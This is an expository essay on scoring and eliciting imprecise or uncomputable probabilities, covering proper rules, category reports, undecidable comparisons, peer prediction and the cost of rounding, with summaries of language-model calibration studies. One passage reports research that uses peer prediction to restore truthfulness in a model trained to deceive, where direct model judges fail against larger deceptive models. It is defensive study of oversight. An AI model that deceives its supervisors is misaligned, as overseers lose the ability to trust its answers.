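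Schervish and colleagues instead keep an ordinary strictly proper rule and ask which single numbers an agent would be willing to report. Suppose its set of probabilities contains only 0.40 and 0.65, perhaps because two experts disagree. If it accepts any report that has the best expected score under at least one of these probabilities, it accepts only 0.40 and 0.65. If it rejects a report only when some alternative has a better expected score under both, it accepts every number from 0.40 to 0.65. Both results hold for any strictly proper rule. But if the agent maximizes its worst expected score, it accepts only 0.5 under the Brier score and only about 0.577 under another rule they describe.

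This tells the employer the range if she can find out which reports the agent finds acceptable. But the agent submits only one of them, and the score gives it no reason to list the others honestly. Asking for buying and selling prices doesn't solve the problem either. Schervish and colleagues point out that if the other side may already know the answer, the safe prices are 0 and 1, which reveal nothing.

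### A number and how far it would move

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis proposes keeping the precise number and adding an estimate of how far it would move with more thought. For instance, a forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12% and add that she would expect her estimate to move by 6 percentage points after another five hours of work. She could also say where she thinks a better forecaster's estimate would fall.

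The coin experts can easily do this. Both report 0.5, but their second numbers differ. One more flip would move the inexperienced expert's credence to either 1/3 or 2/3, a change of about 0.167, and would move the other expert's by about 0.001.

Lewis notes that forecasters can check statements like these by looking back at how far their estimates moved. An employer can also score the statements. If the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual movement, the forecaster's best prediction is the movement she expects. The employer doesn't need to pay for five more hours of work on every question, because the extra work can be limited to a few questions picked at random after all the reports are in.

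However, the forecaster has some control over the movement. She could predict no movement and then do nothing for five hours, or she could adjust her final number. Suppose her final report also gets a Brier score, and she predicted a movement of 0.06 but her credence moved by only 0.02. If the two penalties count equally, she does best by exaggerating the movement by 0.02. If the movement penalty has a hundredth of the weight of the Brier penalty, she exaggerates by only about 0.0004, but she also has less reason to predict the movement carefully. When the forecaster is a program, the employer can avoid most of this manipulation by running it for the extra time herself.

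This works even for an agent approximating Omega. We can check its prediction of where its running total will stand after another trillion steps, although we can't score its opinion about how far the current total is from the limit. But the prediction is only about those steps, not the limit.

### Ranges that someone can check

A report of "between 0.40 and 0.65" can mean that the agent has proved that its probability lies in that range, or that it doesn't know what to think and these numbers seem reasonable. The employer should treat the two cases differently.

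An agent with proved bounds can submit the proof. For lower semicomputable probabilities, the proof is a list of programs that have already produced the relevant outputs, which the employer can rerun. She can pay 1 minus the width of the range if the proof holds up and nothing otherwise, without waiting to see whether A happens. An agent that reports a wider range than it can prove earns less than it could, and one that reports a narrower range earns nothing. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only payments that depend on nothing but the report and whether A happens.

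There is no such proof when the range expresses ignorance. At best, the employer can check many of these ranges together. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen is between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If an agent gives 0.40 to 0.65 for each of 100 events, between 40 and 65 of them should happen. However, an agent can always pass this test by answering 0 to 1 for every event.

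Proved bounds are also often too wide to be useful. For example, an agent with Solomonoff's prior can bound its credence in the next bit, M(x1)/M(x), from below only if it has an upper bound on M(x). The obvious way to get one is to subtract from 1 the probability already counted for other strings of the same length. The resulting bound always includes the probability that the machine stops printing before it reaches that length. If that probability is 0.01 and M(x) is one in a billion, the agent can never prove by this method that its credence is above one in ten million, or below 1 minus one in ten million. To give a narrower range, it has to rely on its own opinion of what the computation will do, which the employer can't check by rerunning programs.

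## The view that one should ask only for categories or comparisons

An agent that can't write out its credence can often still say whether it is above or below a given number. If the credence is 1/π, "between 30% and 40%" is true, whereas any decimal the agent could write out is slightly wrong. On this view, an employer should ask for a *finite report* instead of a number. A finite report is an answer that the agent chooses from a fixed, finite list. The answer to a comparison such as "Is your credence above 0.4?" is a finite report with two options.

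The theorems that make ranges hard to score don't apply to categories, even though a category looks like a range. The employer writes the list of categories, and the agent only has to choose one that is true of a single precise credence. The choice doesn't have to show how much the agent knows.

### Paying for a category

Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, asked when an employer can pay people to answer such questions truthfully, if the payment depends only on the chosen answer and on what happens. For a yes/no event, any division of the credences into intervals works. Suppose the employer wants to know whether a forecaster's credence in rain is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.9, or above 0.9. She can offer these payments:

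| Answer | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Moving down a row, past a boundary b, adds 1 − b if it rains and subtracts b if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence p expects to gain p − b from the move, which is positive exactly when p is above b. A forecaster with a credence of 0.5 expects 0, 0.3 and −0.1 from the three answers, so she picks the middle one.

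The employer could also use a ten-point grid, with the answers 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and pay by the Brier score. The nearest answer is then the best one, so the boundaries fall at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. An agent with a credence of 1/π answers 0.35, which everyone understands to mean "between 0.3 and 0.4". (Under the log score the first boundary would be at about 0.092 instead.)

With three or more outcomes, some divisions fail. Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash, building on Lambert and Shoham, prove in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that suitable payments exist exactly when the beliefs behind the answers form a *power diagram*. To draw one, treat each belief as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. Give each answer a point s, its site, and a number w, its weight. A belief t then belongs to the answer with the smallest value of

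|s − t|² − w,

the squared distance to the site minus the weight. If the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the nearest site.

To prove this, suppose an answer with site s and weight w pays w − |s − o|², where o is the point that gives probability 1 to what happened. This is a Brier score for s plus a bonus of w. By the same algebra as for a single probability, a forecaster with belief t expects w − |s − t|², minus a term that depends only on her own uncertainty. She therefore does best by choosing the answer whose cell in the power diagram contains t. Conversely, one can write any table of payments in this form with suitable sites and weights (the sites needn't be genuine probabilities), so every table sorts beliefs into a power diagram.

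*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who has to name the most likely of sun, rain and snow. Her employer can pay her 1 if she is right and 0 otherwise. The sites of the power diagram are then the three forecasts that give one outcome probability 1, and they have equal weights.

### Questions that no payment can make honest

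Suppose the employer asks instead, "Are you at least 90% sure of one of the three?" Ann gives sun 92%, Bob gives rain 92%, and each gives the other two outcomes 4% apiece, so both should say yes. Carol is halfway between them, with 48% for sun, 48% for rain and 4% for snow, so she should say no. But Carol's expected payment for any answer is the average of Ann's and Bob's, so if they both expect more from saying yes, she does too.

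The beliefs behind each answer must therefore form a convex set, one that contains every mixture of its members. The question doesn't meet this condition even with two outcomes, because "yes" would cover credences below 0.1 and above 0.9 but not those in between.

The employer can find out whether a forecaster is at least 90% sure of some outcome by offering four answers: at least 90% sure of sun, of rain, of snow, or of none of them. The employer pays nothing for the last answer, and for each of the others pays 0.1 if the named outcome happens and deducts 0.9 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives sun a probability of p expects to earn p − 0.9 from the first answer, so she chooses it only if p is at least 0.9. The employer can then count any of the first three answers as a yes.

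Convexity is necessary but not sufficient, as the abstract of a talk at Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* points out. For example, suppose the employer wants to know whether sun is at least 50% likely and, if not, whether rain is more likely than snow. The beliefs behind each of the three answers form a convex set. She pays 1 for correctly saying whether it will be sunny. She then asks only those who said no to choose between rain and snow, and pays another 1 if their choice happens. A forecaster who gives sun 52% and rain 48% should say yes, but expects only 0.52 from doing so and 0.96 from saying no and then choosing rain.

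Charging a fee for saying no doesn't solve this. Suppose two forecasters both give sun exactly 50%. The second question is worth 0.5 to the one who is sure it won't snow but only 0.25 to the one who finds rain and snow equally likely, so no single fee is right for both. The employer has to ask everyone both questions. Borgwardt and Frongillo provide a linear program that checks whether any proposed list of answers has this kind of flaw.

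*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that some of these questions become possible if the employer can observe two independent outcomes, which allows the boundaries between answers to be curved. For a yes/no event with a known probability, being at least 90% sure one way or the other is the same as thinking that two independent trials have at least a 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 probability of matching, and the employer can pay for an honest answer about the match.

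Most events happen only once, but the employer can flip a coin twice. The two coin experts both report 0.5, but the one who has never flipped the coin thinks the next two flips will match with probability 2/3, while the one who has seen 498 flips says about 0.501. The employer can tell them apart by asking whether the chance of a match is above 0.6.

### Credences on a boundary

An agent can answer honestly only if it can work out which category its credence is in. *On the Computability of Finding Capacity-Achieving Codes* (2025) proves that no program can decide, for every computable number, whether the number is below a given fraction.

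Suppose the boundary is at 0.4. For any computer program, we can define a number that equals 0.4 if the program never halts and 0.4 − 1/10ⁿ if it halts at step n. This number is computable, because we can find it to within 1/10ᵏ by running the program for k steps and answering 0.4 if it hasn't halted by then. But anyone who could always tell whether such a number is below 0.4 could solve the halting problem.

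The difficulty arises only with exact ties. If two computable numbers differ, a program can eventually find out which is larger, but no program can always confirm that two numbers are equal when they are, as *Algorithmic homeomorphism of 3-manifolds as a corollary of geometrization* (2015) explains. An agent whose credences are explicit fractions, like a logical inductor's prices, never has this problem. An agent that refines its credence step by step might, when asked to compare it with 0.4, get 0.4000… forever and never answer.

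The employer can't help by announcing that exactly 0.4 counts as "above". Expected payments change continuously with the credence, so both answers must have the same expected payment at 0.4, and the agent has no incentive to follow her convention.

A standard way to avoid the problem is to let the categories overlap. *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) describes the ε-test, which replaces the question of whether x is less than y with a choice between "x is less than y + ε" and "y is less than x + ε". A program can always find one of these that is true. With a boundary of 0.4 and an ε of 0.01, an agent with a computable credence can always truthfully say either "below 0.41" or "above 0.39". Its choice may depend on which approximations it computed, so two agents with the same credence may answer differently.

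Even without overlapping categories, a mistake at a boundary is cheap. Suppose the answers are a distance h apart, the employer pays by the Brier score, and the agent knows its credence p to within d, where d is less than h. If it picks the answer on the wrong side of a boundary, then p must be within d of that boundary. Call the actual distance x. The right answer is h/2 − x away from p and the wrong one is h/2 + x away, so the mistake costs

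(h/2 + x)² − (h/2 − x)² = 2hx,

which is at most 2hd. On the ten-point grid with d = 0.001, that is at most 0.0002. The grid itself can cost more than ten times as much, since an agent with a credence of 0.4 has a regret of 0.0025 whether it answers 0.35 or 0.45.

If the agent could report any number, the same error would lead to a loss of only d², or 0.000001. But the grid increases the loss only when the credence is near a boundary. If the credence is equally likely to be anywhere between two boundaries, an error of size d moves the report across a boundary with probability d/h, and the loss is then hd on average, so the expected loss is again d².

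### A random threshold

The employer can make ties almost impossible by drawing the threshold r uniformly at random between 0 and 1. She then asks whether the agent's credence p is above r. Answering "above" pays 1 − r if the event happens and −r if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is p − r. Answering "below" pays nothing. A wrong answer therefore has a regret equal to the distance between p and r.

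The agent can usually answer after very little computation. In binary, 1/π begins 0.01010001. If r begins 0.011, the first two digits agree and the third is larger in r, so the agent can answer "below". *The expected bit complexity of the von Neumann rejection algorithm* (2015) uses this kind of comparison. Each digit of r matches the corresponding digit of p with probability 1/2, so the agent needs more than n digits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and it needs two digits on average. The comparison continues forever only if every digit matches, which has probability zero.

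*Simulating Events of Unknown Probabilities via Reverse Time Martingales* (Łatuszyński, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that an agent can use if it has error bounds instead of digits. The agent computes increasingly tight lower and upper bounds on p, and stops as soon as r falls outside them. The probability that it needs more than n steps is the gap between the bounds after n steps. If the gap halves at every step, the agent again needs two steps on average. If the gap shrinks only as 1/n, the agent still finishes with probability 1, but its average number of steps is infinite.

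Łatuszyński and colleagues wanted to simulate events whose probabilities they could only approximate, and this method simulates them with exactly the right probabilities. Since the threshold r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with a credence of 1/π says "above" with probability exactly 1/π, although it could never write out all the digits of that number. If the employer repeats the question with 10,000 independent thresholds, the proportion of "above" answers is typically within about 0.005 of the agent's credence, and every answer can be exactly honest.

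Choosing each threshold based on the previous answers would be quicker, but it rewards lying. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.7, and the employer starts at 0.5, then moves to 0.75 if the agent says "above" and to 0.25 if it says "below". An honest agent expects to gain 0.2 from the first question and nothing from the second. An agent that falsely says "below" gains nothing from the first, but can then say "above" at 0.25 and expect to gain 0.45.

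A random threshold r doesn't solve the problem for an agent whose credence, like Omega, is only lower semicomputable. If r is below the credence, the agent's running total eventually passes r, and the agent can then report with certainty that its credence is above r. The employer can rerun the computation to check. If r is above the credence, the total never passes r, but the agent can never be sure that it won't. An agent with a credence of about 0.65 would wait forever on about 35% of the thresholds.

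The employer could set a deadline and have the agent say "below" if its total hasn't passed r by then. The agent then answers wrongly for every threshold between its total and its credence. If the total is l at the deadline, the agent's average regret is (p − l)²/2, which is half the Brier regret of simply reporting l. The factor of a half comes only from the scale of the payments, so the agent gains nothing from being asked for a comparison instead of a number.

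An agent that also has lower bounds for the event's negation can sometimes confirm "below", but the probability of getting no answer is always at least the missing mass.

If an agent's credence is limit computable, the agent can never be sure whether that credence is above or below a random threshold. With probability 1, its estimates eventually stay on one side, but it can't tell when they have stopped crossing. It can only report which side its current estimate is on.

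### Betting at every threshold at once

The employer can ask for a number q instead of drawing one threshold, and treat it as answering "above" for every threshold r below q and "below" for the rest. Averaged evenly over all thresholds, the bets pay q − q²/2 if the event happens and −q²/2 if it doesn't. Doubling these payments gives the outcome (1 or 0) minus the Brier penalty, as Mark Schervish's description of proper rules implies.

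An agent has the same incentive to be honest whether it reports a probability under the Brier score or says whether its probability is above one randomly drawn threshold. Reporting the probability takes more work, because it has to be accurate enough for every threshold the employer might have drawn.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried both methods when training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to answer "I don't know" when unsure of the solution to a maths problem. They first put a random threshold t in every prompt. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t), so answering had a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being right exceeded t.

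This failed, as the model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess has no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from sampling thresholds. The size of the penalties probably also contributed, since a wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 99 points at 0.99.

They then had the model state a confidence with each answer, and averaged the reward over all the thresholds. For this version they rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. With evenly spread thresholds, the model earned a point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. The table shows the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. The last column gives the Brier score the model would have got by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

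| Version of the model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.291 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 0.361 | 0.518 | 0.231 |
| Rewarded with the averaged bets | 0.395 | 0.161 | 0.239 |

Only the last version's confidences were more useful than giving every answer the same confidence. A correct answer had a higher confidence than an incorrect one about 90% of the time, up from 72% before training.

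The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The Brier score fell from 0.762 to 0.341, but the model answered only 5.8% of questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.058 would have scored about 0.055. The model became less overconfident but was still very overconfident about facts, which only partly supports Wu and colleagues' description of calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects.

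They also tried a readout, a probability taken from inside the system instead of from its text. The training algorithm includes a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. Its predictions scored better than the written confidences on BeyondAIME (Brier score 0.141) but worse on SimpleQA (0.525).

### Training on a list of 101 answers

A confidence that a language model writes as a whole percentage is already a finite report. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, designed a training method for this case. After the model answers a question, they look at the probability aᵢ it gives to writing each number i from 0 to 100 as its confidence. With y equal to 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not, the loss is the *tokenized Brier score*,

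Σᵢ aᵢ(y − i/100)².

If the answer is correct with probability η, the expected loss is the average of (η − i/100)² over the numbers i the model might write, plus η(1 − η). It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to 100η, such as 67 when η is 0.667. These numbers form the earlier grid with a spacing of 0.01. If the model's estimate could be off by 0.005, it might write 66 when 67 is nearer, or the reverse, but this adds at most 0.0001 to its expected loss. The loss also penalizes inconsistent answers. If η is 0.67, a model that writes 57 half the time and 77 the other half has an expected loss 0.01 higher than one that always writes 67.

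The training took four minutes on four graphics processors and used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require several steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues tested three models on HotpotQA and four other question sets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Both are averaged over the five sets.

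| Model | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The gains were uneven: Llama's calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA itself, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, whose questions leave the reasoning steps implicit. Ministral's discrimination on StrategyQA was 0.515 after training, barely better than chance, while averaging the untrained model's confidences from three prompts gave 0.622. The theorem identifies the best number to write but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and Li and colleagues note that the result also depends on the data, the model and the optimization.

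They also asked the trained models to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving a percentage, although the training had used only percentages. Llama's average discrimination was 0.651 with the three words, compared with 0.674 with 101 numbers. The untrained model's was 0.572 with the same three words.

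## Whether the question ever gets an answer

The employer can pay the forecaster after seeing whether it rained. But the agents' uncomputable credences are mostly about programs and arithmetic, where the answer may never arrive. For example, if a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it halt. But if it never halts, running it won't show that, because an observer can't rule out that it will halt later.

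### Scoring at a deadline

The obvious remedy is to set a deadline T. Suppose an agent thinks the program has a 30% chance of halting by T and a 5% chance of halting later, so its credence that the program halts is 35%. It also gives a 20% chance that someone will prove by T that the program never halts. Its best report under the Brier score depends on what the employer does if the program is still running at T.

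| If the program is still running at T, the employer | Best report |
|---|---|
| settles the question as "no" | 0.30 |
| settles it as "no" if there is a proof, and otherwise cancels the payment | 0.60 |
| always cancels the payment | 1 |

In the second row, the agent gets a score only in the 30% of cases where the program halts and the 20% where there is a proof, so it reports 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In the third row, it gets a score only if the answer is yes. None of these payments leads the agent to report 0.35.

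A later deadline brings the first number closer to 0.35. But no program can calculate a late enough deadline for each program, because it could then solve the halting problem.

The employer could instead score the report as if the answer were "no" and correct the payment if the program ever halts. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a blog post about prediction markets, suggests a similar arrangement for claims that evidence can only refute, such as "Bob is immortal". The trader gets $1 at the start and returns it if Bob dies. Under the employer's scheme, an agent that cares only about its eventual balance will report 0.35. An agent that puts half the weight on its balance at T will report 0.325, because its best report is a weighted average of the probabilities that the program has halted by each date it cares about.

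Proofs can settle some claims that running a program never would. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis in the programming language Lean on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent programs had checked it. But some programs run forever even though a given formal system contains no proof that they do, so an employer who waits for a proof is paying for a forecast of what people will prove.

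### When even provisional scores fail

Logicians sort statements about whole numbers into the *arithmetical hierarchy*. A statement's level is the number of alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every" that come before a condition that a program can check. "This program halts" is at the first level, because it means that there is a step at which the program halts. "This program halts on every input" is at the second level, because it means that for every input there is such a step. A claim that some frequency converges to one half is at the third level, because it means that for every margin of error there is a point after which every frequency is within that margin of one half.

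Provisional scoring works at the first level, but its natural extension fails at the second. For example, the statement "there is a number at least as large as every number" is false. But if the employer checks it each day t using only the numbers up to t, she will settle it as "yes" every day, because t is at least as large as all of them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, prove that no scoring mechanism works for all statements. They define a scoring mechanism as a program that calculates a score for each statement, report p and day t. As t grows, the score must converge to ln p if the statement is true and to ln(1 − p) if it is false. No such mechanism exists for any class that includes all fourth-level statements. Their proof uses the fact that "this computed sequence converges to this number" is a third-level statement.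 A mechanism would therefore translate every fourth-level statement into an equivalent third-level one, which contradicts a version of Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth.

No mechanism can handle even the second level. Suppose one could, and consider a report of 0.8. The score must converge to −0.22 if the statement is true and to −1.61 if it is false. Each day we could guess "true" if the score is above −0.9 and "false" otherwise, and the guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. The truth of every statement in the class would then be limit computable, which it is not.

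No mechanism that computes daily verdicts can settle on the correct one for every claim of the form "this program halts on every input". For any such mechanism, some program reads its own code and calculates the mechanism's verdicts on the claim that it halts on every input. Given input n, the program goes through the verdicts from day n onwards and halts when it finds "false". If the verdicts settle on "true", "false" stops appearing after some day, so the program runs forever on large inputs and the verdict is wrong. If they settle on "false", the program finds a "false" and halts on every input, so the verdict is also wrong.

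A mechanism can therefore score exactly those statements whose truth is limit computable. One example is "the tenth binary digit of Omega is 1". The employer can score it against the tenth digit of the running total, which eventually stops changing. She will never be sure it has stopped, so even here she can't safely close the account.

The same argument limits what an agent can believe. In a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released with the announcement *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Abram Demski consider an agent whose computable probabilities converge. It seems reasonable to require that the agent become certain of any true first-level claim of the form "every number has this property" as it checks more numbers. They prove that if an agent meets this requirement and some plausible coherence conditions, its credences in some true second-level statements must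 converge to values arbitrarily close to zero.

We can see why from the self-reading program. If a program fails to halt on input 7, the agent becomes certain that it never halts on 7, so its credence that the program halts on every input tends to 0. Suppose that, for every program that halts on every input, the agent's credence stayed above, say, 0.01 in the limit. Then we could eventually get correct verdicts by checking whether the current credence is above 0.005. That is impossible, so the agent's credence must tend to 0.01 or less for some program that halts on every input, and no score will ever arrive to correct it.

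### Betting on a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to replace the missing outcome with a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, an idea they take from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The Verifier moves at each "there is" and the Falsifier at each "for every", and each move is a finite set of numbers. Once the remaining claim is one that a program can check, the winner gets $1. Traders buy and sell the right to play the Verifier's side.

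For the claim "this program halts on every input", the Falsifier might choose inputs 7 and 12. The Verifier then names step numbers, such as 500 and 9,000. The employer runs the program on both inputs for 9,000 steps, and the Verifier wins if it has halted on both. The game ends after finitely many moves without establishing whether the program halts on every input.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence constructively true if some program playing the Verifier's side beats every program that plays against it, and constructively false if some program playing the opposing side does the same. Their main theorem is that the market price tends to $1 for every constructively true sentence and to $0 for every constructively false one.

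This claim can't be correct as stated, because for every second-level sentence either the Verifier or the Falsifier can win. If a program halts on every input, the Verifier can win by running it on the chosen inputs and naming the steps at which it halts. If it runs forever on input 7, the Falsifier can win by always naming 7. The claim would therefore imply that the prices converge to the truth of every second-level sentence, which the self-reading program rules out because the prices are computable.

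The gap is probably the proof's assumption that a trader with a winning strategy will collect the money. The rules let players pass while they compute, so a Verifier who has to find when the program halts on input 7 can keep running it and passing forever, and the Falsifier never gets the $1. A time limit on moves would fix this, but the price would then depend on how quickly the players can find good moves.

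Even with that repair, the price isn't a credence in the sentence. The blog post reads it as the probability that the traders "will construct" winning moves. This can be very different from the probability of truth. Consider the following third-level sentence:

For every program there is a number of steps such that, if the program hasn't halted by then, it never will.

This is trivially true. If the program halts, the number can be the step at which it halts, and if it doesn't, any number works. A logically competent agent therefore has credence 1 in it. But to win the game, the Verifier has to name a large enough number for whatever program the Falsifier chooses, and a program that could always do this would solve the halting problem. A trader that expects the Verifier to name too small a number 30% of the time should pay only 70 cents to play the Verifier's side.

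According to the post, the cost of finding a strategy may affect the price. A practical market might therefore charge separately for good players, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest. Logical induction avoids the game by paying out on theorems, but its prices for undecidable sentences then depend on which formal system supplies the theorems.

### Scoring against other forecasters

An employer who can't observe the answer can still compare different agents' reports. *Peer prediction*, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report.

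For example, suppose two analysts each test whether a program will ever halt. Both start with a credence of 0.5, and each test is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one analyst's result is "halts", the probability that the other's is also "halts" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The employer asks each analyst for her result. The employer treats a report of "halts" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other analyst will report "halts", treats "doesn't halt" as a forecast of 0.32, and applies the Brier score. If the other analyst is honest, the expected penalty is about 0.218 for an honest report and about 0.347 for a lie.

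With an ordinary scoring rule, a forecaster does best by being honest whatever anyone else does. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) explains that when a forecaster is scored against a peer's report, that report is also an agent's choice, so we can only ask which sets of strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Honesty is an equilibrium here, but so is always saying "halts", which gives each analyst a penalty of 0.32², or about 0.102, less than half the penalty for honesty.

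Better payments can remove this temptation in some cases. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows how to choose and adjust the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium when there are two possible signals and the agents are in symmetric positions. The employer must know the agents' shared prior to do this. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), if she doesn't know it, a large class of mechanisms can't make honesty pay strictly more than certain schemes in which everyone swaps the labels, for example by saying "halts" to mean "doesn't halt".

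The two agents' information must also be related. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a peer-prediction scheme that an internal reviewer rejected, points out that if an agent's information doesn't help it predict the report used to score it, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score forecasters against someone who knows more than they do. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability. After each report the market closes with some small probability. The last forecaster's report r then stands in for the outcome, and a forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q receives

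r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because nobody well enough informed comes after them.

A forecaster does best under this payment by reporting the value she expects r to have. If she is honest and the later forecasters believe her, that value is her own credence, since she can't expect better-informed people to move it in any particular direction. But she may be able to influence r by exaggerating. If the others follow her, they may all end up near 0.9 instead of 0.6, and agreement on a more extreme number pays more. The expected log score is −0.33 for agreement on 0.9, compared with −0.67 for 0.6.

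Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by putting enough independent information between her and the final forecaster that her report has little influence on the final one. If 21 later forecasters each bring a new test that is right 80% of the time, then by their bound, her expectation of r stays within 0.01 of her true credence even if she reports falsely. Honesty is then an equilibrium, or nearly one, if the forecasters share a prior and their information is independent given the true answer. If everyone reports the same number, nobody improves on the previous report, so they all receive nothing.

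Little practical evidence supports settling markets at their own final prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The researchers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected it to settle on the real outcomes, so this doesn't show that they would have been as accurate without that expectation. The review calls a market that everyone knows will settle at its own price a bubble without fundamental value.

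The evidence for language models is more direct. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict the answers of other models. Training with this reward restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost when it was trained to deceive, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. A model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

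These experiments checked their results using questions with known answers, and they tested whether models give true answers, not whether they state their exact credences. The honesty guarantee is again an equilibrium result, and it requires either a shared prior or a group of models large and varied enough to make honesty approximately optimal. The reward also can't distinguish a truth that all the models know from a mistake they all learned from the same data.

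Agents approximating the same uncomputable number are especially likely to share mistakes. Suppose a series of forecasters all use the same program to approximate a credence of 0.7 from below. The first has reached 0.40, and the last will have reached 0.45 when the market closes. The payment then rewards the first forecaster for reporting 0.45. Adding more forecasters doesn't supply the independent information that the guarantee requires, because each one only runs the same program for longer.

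## How many digits carry information

For questions whose outcomes become known, an employer can ask how many digits of a forecaster's probability carry information. A forecaster who says 37% may have a reason to prefer it to 40%, or she may have added a digit to a guess. Intelligence analysts have argued about this for decades. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, quote a leading textbook's question about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance besides greater conviction. Part of the answer comes from arithmetic, and the rest comes from rounding real forecasts and scoring them again.

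### What rounding costs

Suppose a forecaster rounds her credence to the nearest point on a grid with spacing h. Her rounding error x lies between −h/2 and h/2. If her credences fall evenly between the grid points, every error in that range is equally likely. Her Brier regret is x², so on average she loses

(1/h) ∫ x² dx = h²/12,

where the integral runs from −h/2 to h/2. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 costs about 0.00083, and rounding to the nearest 0.01 costs a hundredth of that.

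If the employer deducts $100 times the Brier score from the forecaster's pay for each question, rounding to tenths costs her about 8 cents a question on average. Luck matters far more, since with a credence of 0.7 she loses $9 if the event happens and $49 if it doesn't.

Luck also hides the rounding from the employer. Suppose the right probability is p and the forecaster reports p + d. With y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, her report does worse than p on that question by

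(p + d − y)² − (p − y)² = d² + 2d(p − y).

The second term averages zero, so the average difference is d². But the second term varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)), which equals d when p is 0.5. Over n questions, the average difference then has a standard error of d/√n. To pass the usual 95% test it has to reach 1.96 standard errors, so d² = 1.96d/√n, and

n = 1.96²/d² ≈ 3.84/d².

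An error of 0.05 therefore takes about 1,500 questions to detect, and an error of 0.01 takes about 38,000. A forecaster who answers 100 questions a year would need about 15 years for the first and 380 for the second. Even then, the test detects the error only half the time, because luck pushes the difference below the threshold as often as above it. An employer who wants to detect the error 80% of the time needs twice as many questions.

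If the errors all go in the same direction, she can detect them with fewer questions by comparing the number of events with the forecast. When a forecaster always says 0.55 and the true probability is 0.5, this takes only 0.96/d² questions, or 384. Comparing scores takes four times as many, because p and p + d score equally well when the true probability is halfway between them. She therefore needs enough data to tell which side of that midpoint the true probability is on, and it is only d/2 away. But rounding errors go in both directions, so counting events doesn't reveal them.

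Rounding gives an average squared error of h²/12, so the number of questions is about 46/h². The table assumes probabilities near 0.5 and a hypothetical employer who has both the rounded and unrounded reports.

| Grid spacing | Average Brier cost | Questions needed to detect the cost |
|---|---|---|
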